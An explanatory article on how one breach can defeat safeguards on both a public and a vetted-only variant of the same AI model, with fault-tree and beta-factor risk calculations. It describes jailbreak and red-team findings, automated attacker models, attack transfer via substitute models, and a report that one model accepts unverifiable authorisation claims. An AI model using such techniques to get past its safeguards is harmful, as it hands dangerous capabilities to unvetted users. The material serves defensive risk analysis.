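# Correlated safeguard failures across public and restricted variants of one AI model

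## Public and restricted variants, and the safeguards on each

A correlated safeguard failure occurs when a single cause defeats the safeguards on two or more AI systems at once. Such failures became a practical concern in 2026, when some developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, began to offer one model in two forms. Anyone may use the *public variant*, which has all the safeguards. The *restricted variant* has some safeguards turned off and is open only to users the developer has vetted. For example, a vetted security team can have it write an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine) to test the team's own defences. An ability that the developer intends only for vetted users is a *reserved capability*, and *exposure* occurs when an unvetted user obtains one.

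Whether a problem with one variant spreads to the other depends first on what they share. A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given text. Ordinary software around the weights takes in requests, filters them, checks accounts and stores logs. Two variants with the same weights share any safeguard trained into them, but the developer can set the filters and account rules differently for every customer.

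### The layers of protection

*Refusal training* acts on the model itself. A language model first learns from a large amount of text, and its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, which includes declining harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of those weights has it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also keeps internal "helpful-only" versions without refusal training, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Its testers used one to measure how much help a model could give with biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

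A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer can retrain it, tighten it or switch it off for one customer without changing the main model. A classifier can still depend on the main model, however. In Anthropic's two-stage system for cybersecurity, a probe reads the main model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and passes suspicious traffic to a second language model. The system then uses the outputs of both the probe and the second model to determine whether to block the conversation.

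When a classifier blocks a request, a developer can simply refuse it or use *fallback*, which passes the request to a less capable model so that the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. When Fable 5 came out, Claude's website and apps used fallback automatically and showed a notice naming the model that had replied. Programmers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason unless they had opted in to fallback. A false alarm inconveniences the user less under fallback than under refusal, so a developer can use a more sensitive classifier. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. It said they fired in under 5% of sessions on average.

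*Account checks* determine who may use a variant. Before granting access to a restricted variant, the developer reviews the person or organisation and the intended use. *Monitoring* happens after the model has replied. It can detect patterns that no single request reveals, such as an attack spread over many requests, and it leads to closing an account or repairing a classifier rather than blocking a reply. With the June launch, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on both variants, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on later models of similar or greater capability.

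### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. When Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, it observed that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. A narrow jailbreak works for one task or a small group of related tasks, while a *universal jailbreak* works for a wide range of harmful tasks. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four axes as capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A narrow jailbreak can therefore still be serious if what it unlocks is dangerous enough and easy to put to use.

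Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks comes from its earlier work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic assumed that a person building such a weapon would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months, so a single forbidden answer would not get them far. This reasoning applies less well to software, where a single working exploit may be all an intruder needs. Anthropic argues that widespread abuse in cybersecurity also involves long, multi-step tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and it weighted the training data of its cyber classifiers toward such tasks. The argument is plausible for abuse at scale, but less reassuring about a skilled attacker who needs help with only one step.

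Anthropic does not expect to stop every universal jailbreak. It called complete prevention probably impossible and aims instead to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely, which makes monitoring part of the defence. How to classify a jailbreak became a public dispute in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a bypass that the company described as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

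### Three ways to build a pair

A developer can give the public and restricted variants the same weights but different safeguards. It can also fine-tune one variant (train it further on selected material) from a shared base, or restrict a separate, more capable model and offer the public a less capable one of the same lineage. People call the restricted variant "stronger" in each case, but they mean something different each time.

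When two variants share the same weights, the restricted one is stronger only because its safeguards are off. The public one has every reserved capability too, behind its classifiers. Claude Fable, the public variant, and Claude Mythos, the restricted one, are such a pair. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, gives scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. The scores differ widely in a domain where the classifiers fire. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, a model must turn known crashes in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model Fable 5 falls back to, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic said it published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers fired consistently across these tests and left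 it performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The tenfold difference between the two variants is therefore due entirely to safeguards.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of the restricted variant, which may make it better at the work or only less likely to refuse it. Test scores rise in either case, so they cannot on their own separate new skill from fewer refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fine-tuned variant. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes it as trained specifically for cybersecurity tasks on the basis of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. The public model lacks any skill the extra training added, but it already has any ability that the training exposed only by reducing refusals.

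When the restricted variant is a separate model, it is stronger in the everyday sense, because the public model's weights contain much less of the reserved capability, or none, even if its safeguards fail. The two models may still share training data, training methods or classifiers. Anthropic's line-up in the spring of 2026 roughly fit this arrangement. Vetted partners had Claude Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit in 70.8% of attempts on the Firefox test, and the public had the Opus models. However, Opus was a product in its own right, and nobody offered it as a version of Mythos Preview.

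### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, April to November 2026

Mythos Preview had no public variant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, described it as the company's most capable model to date. Because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, Anthropic restricted it to Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The company said at the time that it hoped to offer models with this level of ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

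Anthropic judged that it had reached that point on 9 June, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. Fable 5 came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), and work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. The safeguard on AI development at first worked differently from the others, but within two days Anthropic changed it so that it too triggered fallback to an Opus model.

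The safeguards removed from Mythos 5 depend on who is using it. Glasswing partners received it without the cyber safeguards. For a planned biology programme, Anthropic intended to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a vetted biologist who asked for an exploit would face the same cyber classifiers as a member of the public. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called this second configuration Mythos 5 in one passage and Fable 5 with safeguards removed in another. The name hardly matters because the underlying weights are the same, and "Mythos" is best understood as a label for several safeguard settings.

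Both variants went offline during the June suspension. When Anthropic redeployed them, it repeated that they share one underlying model. The next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them states more precisely that the two have "identical model weights".

Fable 5.1 now lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, which Anthropic regards as more often an attacker's technique. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported 85% fewer classifier interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Cybersecurity requests that trigger the classifiers still fall back to Opus 4.8, while the model behind the classifiers has improved, so the gap between what Fable users receive for these requests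 and what the same weights can do has grown. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0%).

Vetted life scientists could have Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards relaxed through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic promised the equivalent for security work, through its Cyber Verification Program, "in the near future". Meanwhile, every customer on the Claude Enterprise plan could use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a codebase for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Its users have only indirect access to the restricted variant, and the product's limits and the model's safeguards both restrict what they can obtain. Claude Security is therefore a third form of access, alongside public access and vetting.

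Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as "the same underlying model". Organisations can now apply for Mythos through either verification programme. In most Claude applications, flagged cyber requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a reading of the new system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found no difference between the variants except more permissive safeguards on Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The Cyber Verification Program also covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so each of these also has a public and a more permissive form, under a single name.

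### How OpenAI divides access

OpenAI began with access rules and added special models later. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published by OpenAI on 5 February 2026, announced baseline safeguards for all users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and a trial of wider access for trusted defenders. OpenAI later published a demonstration in which GPT-5.5 was asked for an exploit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. With default safeguards, the model could decline and offer a harmless version scanner instead, while with Trusted Access it wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it.

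OpenAI's example looks like one model under two sets of safeguards, as with Fable and Mythos, but here the default model wrote the refusal itself, whereas with Fable, classifiers outside the model intervene. If the weights are the same, trusted status must change how the model responds, perhaps through instructions sent with the request. The demonstration does not show how OpenAI does this.

OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview. The news site Pulse 2.0 describes it as more permissive and meant for a smaller, more closely vetted group, while GPT-5.5 remained OpenAI's main recommendation for security work. A model can be made more permissive with or without changing its weights, so GPT-5.5-Cyber could belong to either of the first two types. GPT-5.6-Cyber clearly comes from further training. Alongside it, OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Members of Daybreak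 Blue do authorised defensive work, such as malware analysis and code review, using general models including GPT-5.6 Sol, under what OpenAI calls "system-level safeguards". Daybreak Red covers more advanced defence and offensive tasks. OpenAI therefore combines two of the three designs, with vetted access to a general model in one tier and a specially trained model in the tier above.

The practice seems to have continued into the next generation. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 lists a "GPT-6 Cyber" that scored 61% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but the two scores are not comparable because each laboratory ran its own set of tasks. The page gives no cybersecurity score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and lists no restricted Google model, so it does not show whether Google follows the same practice.

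### Which safeguards Fable and Mythos share

Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos's safeguards do not quite agree. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card mentions "more permissive safeguards", while the notes on testing describe a model "which has no safeguards". The second phrase cannot apply to refusal training, because the same document reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It most likely refers to a test set-up with the classifiers off, which Anthropic says matches what users with cyber access to Mythos receive.

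Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, so findings about how readily Mythos refuses also apply to Fable. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Fable 5.1 has the same weakness, with classifiers in front of it.

The table lists the safeguard layers for version 5, based on the system card and the launch announcement. Mythos has two columns because Anthropic lifts its safeguards by domain. The biology column shows the programme as Anthropic planned it in June.

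| Layer | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 for cyber partners | Mythos 5 for biology researchers | Standing, and what Anthropic leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | On | On | On | Shared through the weights. Unsaid: whether any setting for vetted users softens it |
| Older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons | On | On, by implication | Unclear | Shared at least in part. Anthropic mentions controlled exemptions. Unsaid: whether biology researchers receive them |
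| Cybersecurity probe and classifier | On | Lifted | On | Lifted for one group only. Unsaid: whether the probe still screens partners' traffic without blocking it |
| Broad biology and chemistry classifiers | On | On, by implication | Lifted | Lifted for one group only. For cyber partners, Anthropic names only the cyber safeguards as lifted |
| Classifiers for distillation and frontier AI development | On | Unsaid | Unsaid | Anthropic describes them only as safeguards on Fable |
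| Fallback | To Opus 4.8 | Unsaid | Unsaid | Documented for Fable. Unsaid: what follows a block on Mythos in a domain that is still guarded |
| Vetting of users | None | Required | Required | Restricted variant only |
| 30-day retention for monitoring | On | On | On | Shared. Unsaid: whether the same detection systems review both variants |

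## What a breach of one variant can expose in the other

The question of whether a jailbreak of one variant exposes the other covers four events. *Leakage* is when an unvetted user gets a reserved capability out of the public variant without using the restricted one. *Transfer* is when a jailbreak that works on the public variant also defeats whatever safeguards remain on the restricted one. *Preparation* is when someone uses the restricted variant to develop attacks on the public one. A *shared response* is a patch or shutdown aimed at one variant that also affects the other. Which of these can happen depends largely on how the developer built the two variants.

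### Leakage

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, someone who gets fully past those safeguards has the same capabilities that a Glasswing partner has through Mythos 5. They don't need a Mythos account, so even strict vetting by Anthropic wouldn't stop them.

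A full jailbreak in this sense has to do much more than draw out one forbidden answer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the think tank CNAS for how the US government should assess jailbreaks, includes a measure called depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, for a conversation, or for long work that the model carries out as an agent. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards, its testers had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, according to Anthropic's system card. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of malicious agent work, but they could not reliably get long tasks completed. The institute called these results interim and was still improving the attack when Fable 5 came out.

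The jailbreak must also leave the model competent. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes how jailbreaks that make a model more willing to help typically make its work much worse, so an attacker may get Fable to comply without getting Mythos-level results.

A narrow jailbreak gives an attacker help only with the task it unblocks. Before the launch, participants in a public bug bounty made roughly 100,000 attempts on a copy of Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for one of the simpler tasks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier approach to the launch safeguards and got a similarly guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The same success against Fable 5 would have helped an attacker with that task, but the classifiers would still have blocked the rest of the reserved capability. Anthropic's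 draft severity scale still lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating for a single output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

Some bypasses expose no capability that was worth reserving for the restricted variant. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and said that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended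 Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two weeks after the suspension, CNAS still considered the severity contested. Anthropic's comparison covers what Fable 5 produced for the Amazon researchers, so it is weaker evidence about what else other people might have produced with the same technique.

Whether a leak counts as exposure also depends on what other developers' models can do at the time. Anthropic's scale measures capability gain against the tools attackers already have, and scoring stops if the gain is zero. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool did would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. By the same logic, an ability is no longer worth reserving for the restricted variant once widely available models have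 it.

### Transfer

A jailbreak that transfers from the public variant to the restricted one helps only someone who has access to the restricted variant and wants something its safeguards still block. A Glasswing partner can get an exploit from Mythos 5 without a jailbreak, but a vetted biologist would need a jailbreak under Anthropic's June plan, which kept the cyber safeguards on. If both variants run the same cyber classifiers, a jailbreak that works on Fable 5 would probably work on Mythos 5 too, because the underlying model is the same.

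However, the biologist could have used the same jailbreak on Fable 5, so transfer between variants with identical weights adds little to leakage. It mainly opens two domains in one session, which could help with a project that needs both. Transfer also matters for plainly criminal requests, which refusal training may still block on a variant without classifiers. An intruder on a cyber partner's account could reuse a jailbreak that had already overcome refusal training on Fable 5.

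Jailbreak transfer matters more when the variants' weights differ, because the restricted variant then has abilities that an attacker cannot get by breaching the public one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent the same text internally. A fine-tuned variant starts out very similar to its base. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from their pretrained model, and that an attacker with access only to the pretrained model can exploit them. This makes transfer plausible between a pair such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. However, the attackers in that paper worked from a released pretrained model, while a customer of a commercial service usually sees only the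 model's answers.

More people may be able to reach a restricted variant than have been vetted to use it. For example, an Enterprise customer who tried to use Claude Security for more than scanning and patching would face Mythos 5.1's safeguards without having passed its vetting.

### Preparation

An attacker can use a restricted variant to help devise attacks or as a target to practice on. Anthropic's testing gives some idea of how useful the first could be. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 and had it try to get models to complete short cyber tasks, with up to 400 turns per attempt. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 with default safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had defensive uses. The figures do not measure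 how well Mythos 5, a considerably stronger model than Opus 4.7, would do as the attacker.

Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when the attacker first trains a substitute model to imitate the target, even if the training uses only the target's answers to harmless requests. A Mythos user can practice against Fable's refusal training without a substitute, because Mythos has the same weights. Practice on Mythos reveals much less about Fable's cyber classifiers if Mythos runs without them. Anthropic noted a similar limit in its public bug bounty, where the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were close to Fable 5's but not identical, because the activation probe has to match the model it reads.

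A vetted security researcher gains little from developing a cyber jailbreak for Fable, since Mythos already writes exploits for them. They could, however, pass the jailbreak to people without access to Mythos, or develop one that gives them access to biology capabilities. An intruder on a stolen account gains more. Anthropic can close the account to end their use of Mythos, but a jailbreak developed in the meantime will still give them the reserved capability through Fable until Anthropic finds and blocks it.

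### Shared response

A shared response to a breach gives nobody a new capability, but it burdens legitimate users. Which users it affects depends on what the response changes. If Anthropic retrained the model to refuse more, both variants would change unless it kept two sets of weights. A new classifier affects only the configurations that run it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. The extra flags affected Fable users but presumably not Glasswing partners, for whom Anthropic had lifted the cyber safeguards.

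A legal order need not follow these technical distinctions. The June order applied to both variants, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both variants off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The variants' return was less closely linked than their shutdown. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. CNAS lists milder responses, such as patching the jailbreak or requiring verified identity. Even cutting off public access would in principle leave a restricted variant running.

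### How the design of the pair changes the exposure

| | Same weights, different safeguards | Restricted variant fine-tuned from a shared base | Restricted variant is a separate, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Yes. A full jailbreak yields the whole reserved capability | In part. The public variant lacks skills that the extra training added | Little. A full jailbreak yields only what the weaker model can do |
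| Transfer | Likely where the same safeguards remain, but adds little to leakage | Plausible, through weaknesses inherited from the base | Possible, depending on how similar the models and classifiers are |
| Preparation | Yes. The restricted variant is both assistant and exact practice copy, apart from the classifiers | Yes, with a close practice copy | Yes, mainly as an assistant |
| Shared response | Retraining affects both. A classifier patch affects only configurations that run it | A flaw in the base may require work on both | Only through shared classifiers or accounts, or an order that covers both |

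When the public variant is a separate, weaker model, the gap between it and the restricted model depends on the task. On the Firefox exploit test, Mythos Preview succeeded about eight times as often as Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability from a general description, Anthropic measured 78.1% for Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. A full jailbreak of Opus 4.8 would therefore give an attacker nearly all of Mythos Preview's ability to reproduce known flaws, but little of its ability to turn crashes into working exploits. A developer that relies on the public model being weaker has to compare the two models on each ability it wants to restrict.

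### A fault tree for the reserved capability

Safety engineers use a fault tree to work out how a system can fail. They start with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and trace the failures that could cause it. Any one of the failures below an OR gate is enough, while all of those below an AND gate must occur. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues in 1981. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on the method.

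For two variants with the same weights, the tree is short:

```
   An unvetted user obtains the reserved capability
                          |
                          OR
                          |
            +-------------+-------------+
            |                           |
  Public safeguards fail      Access control fails
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a year the public safeguards have a probability of 0.02 of failing badly enough to give away the reserved capability, and access control has a probability of 0.01 of doing so. A bypass that only unlocks what other models already offer does not count as a failure. If the two failures are independent, the probability that neither occurs is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the probability of the top event is 1 − 0.9702 = 0.0298.

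| Improvement | Public safeguards fail | Access control fails | Top event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0298 |
| Access risk cut tenfold | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0210 |
| Public risk cut tenfold | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0120 |
| Both cut tenfold | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0030 |

Most of the total risk comes from the weaker route. Even flawless vetting would leave a risk of 0.02, because an attacker can still target the public variant. Once the developer has cut the public risk to 0.002, access control becomes the weaker route, and further improvements to the classifiers reduce the total only slightly. The real probabilities are unknown, and either could be larger. Anyone can attack the public variant as often as its monitoring allows, but a single stolen account may be enough to reach the restricted one.

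If the restricted variant is a separate model and the public one lacks the capability, the left branch disappears and the risk falls to 0.01. With a fine-tuned pair, the left branch remains for any ability the public model already has. For every design, a complete tree would also include theft of the weights, which bypasses both public safeguards and access control. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state actor making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

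### Losses that need one failure and losses that need two

*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines minimal cut sets as the smallest combinations of component failures that can cause the top event. The tree above has two, each a single failure. Whether the two failures tend to occur together hardly affects the chance of such a loss. If the public safeguards fail with probability 0.02 and access control with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is 0.03 if they never fail together, and 0.02 if access control fails only when the public safeguards do.

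Correlation matters much more when a loss requires two failures. Suppose a separate restricted model writes exploits for vetted security teams but still blocks advanced biology, and its public counterpart knows too little biology to be worth attacking. An outsider who wants help with biology must get into the restricted model and then defeat its remaining safeguards. If the chance of getting in is 0.01, the chance of defeating the safeguards is 0.02, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.0002. If everyone who gets in already has a jailbreak that transfers from the public model, the chance is 0.01, which is fifty times higher. Formulas for shared causes estimate where the true value lies between such limits.

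The left branch of the tree can also contain two failures, because a harmful request to Fable may have to get past both refusal training and a classifier. Suppose refusal training fails with probability 0.2 and the classifier with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the branch has the probability of 0.02 used above. If every jailbreak that beats the classifier also beats refusal training, the branch has a probability of 0.1, and the risk of the top event rises from 0.0298 to 0.109. That increase is far larger than any that a link between public safeguards and access control could cause.

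For a company with a spare model, losing service can likewise take two failures. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without fallback, so a company with access to both could keep one as a spare for most of its work. In June a single order removed both. A company whose spare was Opus 4.8 could have carried on with a weaker model.

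## Calculating failures that share a cause

In the biology example above, an outsider had to get into a separate restricted model and then past its remaining safeguards. The chance of both was 0.0002 if the two failures were independent, and 0.01 if every intruder already had a working jailbreak. Nuclear engineers faced a similar range when estimating how often a pump and its backup would fail together. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 took the geometric mean of the two limits, a convention with little data behind it. In the biology example, this would give about 0.0014. Engineers have since developed methods for *common-cause failures*, in which two or more components fail because of one shared cause. These methods use failure records and knowledge of the design to estimate where in the range the true figure lies.

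### Root causes, coupling factors and defences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, sponsored one of the standard guides, the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, which came out in two volumes in 1988 and 1989. It defines two events as independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, and as dependent otherwise. Common-cause events are dependent events in which components fail at the same time, or nearly so, directly because of a shared cause.

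This definition excludes cascades, in which the failure of one component makes another fail. Analysts usually include cascades and visibly shared parts in the fault tree, and use common-cause formulas for the dependence that remains. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a fault tree should show their refusal training as one component, not two similar ones. A jailbreak may still work on only one of the variants if, for example, the developer sends them different standing instructions with each request. The formulas are more useful for separate but similar safeguards, such as two classifiers trained by the same team.

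A *root cause* is the underlying reason a component failed. The guide lists four kinds: faults within the equipment, human error, harsh conditions inside the plant, and events outside it. A *coupling factor* is whatever exposes several components to the same root cause. Suppose a technician misreads a procedure and sets a valve wrongly, then sets the backup valve the same way that afternoon. The misreading is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same person followed the same procedure for both valves. Managers can address the root cause by rewriting the procedure, or break the coupling by having someone else set the backup on another day. Breaking the coupling leaves each valve as likely to fail as before but makes it less likely that both will fail.

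The same analysis applies to jailbreaks. Two classifiers may miss the same form of request because the examples used to train both didn't include it. This gap is the root cause, and the shared examples are the coupling factor. Filling the gap protects both classifiers against that form of request. Having a second team gather separate examples for one classifier may also give some protection against gaps that nobody has found yet. The method has always covered more than worn-out parts, because errors in design and maintenance turned out to be the main causes of shared-cause failures in the nuclear, aircraft and chemical industries.

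The guide classifies couplings as functional (shared equipment or inputs), spatial (a shared location) or human (shared design, manufacture, maintenance or procedures). The table applies these categories to a public and a restricted variant.

| Coupling factor | Kind | What could fail on both variants | Defence against the coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Functional | One way of prompting overcomes refusal training on both | Train the variants separately |
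| Safety data | Human | Both sets of safeguards miss requests that the training examples left out | Have separate teams gather examples |
| Classifiers | Functional if one classifier screens both variants, human if two have the same design | Both let the same harmful request through | Use classifiers of different designs |
| Staff | Human | One team's misjudgement of what is dangerous sets the limits for both | Have an outside team review one of them |
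| Patches | Human | A faulty update weakens both on the same day | Update one variant first and test it |

Spatial coupling has little to do with jailbreaks, although an intruder who copied the weights from a shared data centre would have both variants.

Some of these defences have drawbacks. Separate training would remove the main saving of the same-weights design, in which the developer trains one model and sells it twice. Staggering patches protects against a faulty update, but it leaves one variant vulnerable for longer when the patch fixes a known jailbreak. A developer might reasonably stagger routine updates and apply urgent repairs to both variants at once.

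### The beta factor

Karl Fleming introduced the simplest common-cause formula in 1975. It applies to two identical components, each of which fails with probability Q. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other. Both components therefore fail from a shared cause with probability βQ, and each fails independently with probability (1 − β)Q.

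Both components fail if the shared cause occurs. They also both fail if each happens to fail for its own reasons, and because those reasons are independent, the probability of this is (1 − β)Q multiplied by itself. Adding the two gives:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice any period in which the shared cause and both separate failures occur, but the error is negligible when Q is small.

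Suppose the safeguards on each variant fail with probability 0.01 and β is 0.1. The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the probability that both fail, and separate failures contribute (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081, for a total of 0.001081. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.01² = 0.0001. A shared cause behind a tenth of the failures therefore makes a double failure almost eleven times as likely.

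More than nine-tenths of the result comes from the shared cause, which limits what a developer can gain by strengthening each safeguard. If better safeguards cut Q from 0.01 to 0.001 and β stays at 0.1, the chance of a double failure falls about tenfold, to about 0.0001. If the safeguards were independent, it would fall a hundredfold. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind helps even less. With Q at 0.01 and a shared cause that defeats all three, the chance that everything fails is 0.001 + 0.009³, or 0.0010007, only 7% lower than with two.

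Dividing the chance of a double failure by Q also gives the chance that the second component fails given that the first has failed. Here that chance is 0.108, up from 0.01 before the first failure. The NRC reasons similarly when it rates safety lapses at reactors. If a deficiency could have affected all the redundant parts of a system, the agency adjusts the probability of common-cause failure, and in its experience this adjustment often accounts for much of a lapse's significance. Likewise, a confirmed jailbreak of the public variant is evidence that the restricted one is vulnerable too, even before anyone has tried it there. But the developer can test the jailbreak on the restricted variant directly, so the estimate matters mainly in the first hours.

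### When correlation raises the risk and when it lowers it

For some losses a single failure is enough, and the relevant figure is then the chance that at least one component fails. Adding the two separate probabilities counts the double failures twice, so one has to subtract them once:

P(at least one fails) = 2Q − P(both fail)

Any increase in the chance that both fail therefore lowers, by the same amount, the chance that at least one fails. The table shows this for Q = 0.01.

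| β | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.000100 | 0.019900 |
| 0.01 | 0.000198 | 0.019802 |
| 0.1 | 0.001081 | 0.018919 |
| 0.5 | 0.005025 | 0.014975 |
| 1 (always together) | 0.010000 | 0.010000 |

Going from independence to complete dependence makes a double failure a hundred times as likely, but only halves the chance of at least one failure. Correlation below an AND gate can therefore raise the probability of failure by a far larger factor than correlation below an OR gate can lower it.

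The fault tree in the previous section has both an OR gate and an AND gate. Correlation would slightly lower the risk of exposure at the OR gate, which is at the top. At the AND gate below it, refusal training and a classifier, with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, must both fail. The beta-factor formula assumes equal components, so it needs a small change. One common choice is to apply β to the lower probability, since a shared cause cannot account for more failures than the better component has. With β = 0.3, the shared cause has a probability of 0.03. That leaves 0.17 for refusal training and 0.07 for the classifier, whose product is about 0.012. The chance that both fail is then about 0.042, compared with 0.02 if they were independent. With an access-control risk of 0.01, the overall risk of exposure rises from 0.030 to about 0.052.

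Correlation does not change the average number of failures. Two safeguards, each with Q = 0.01, produce an average of 0.02 failures per period whatever β is, but with a high β more of those failures happen together. If losing both variants does exactly twice as much harm as losing one, the expected harm stays the same. It rises with β for a company that keeps one variant as a spare, because the company can switch over if it loses only one. An attacker seeking a reserved capability that both variants have needs only one safeguard to fail, so a β that is a serious problem for continuity of service can be a minor one for exposure.

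### Estimating beta from the defences

A new design has no failure record, so engineers often estimate β from a checklist of its defences. One such checklist is in Annex D of part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdown systems in refineries. Its questions cover the separation of the components, the diversity of their designs, their complexity, engineers' experience with them, the analysis of past failures, written procedures, staff training, and protection and testing against environmental stress. Each defence in place earns points, and the total determines β.

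| Total score | β for logic units | β for sensors and final elements such as valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

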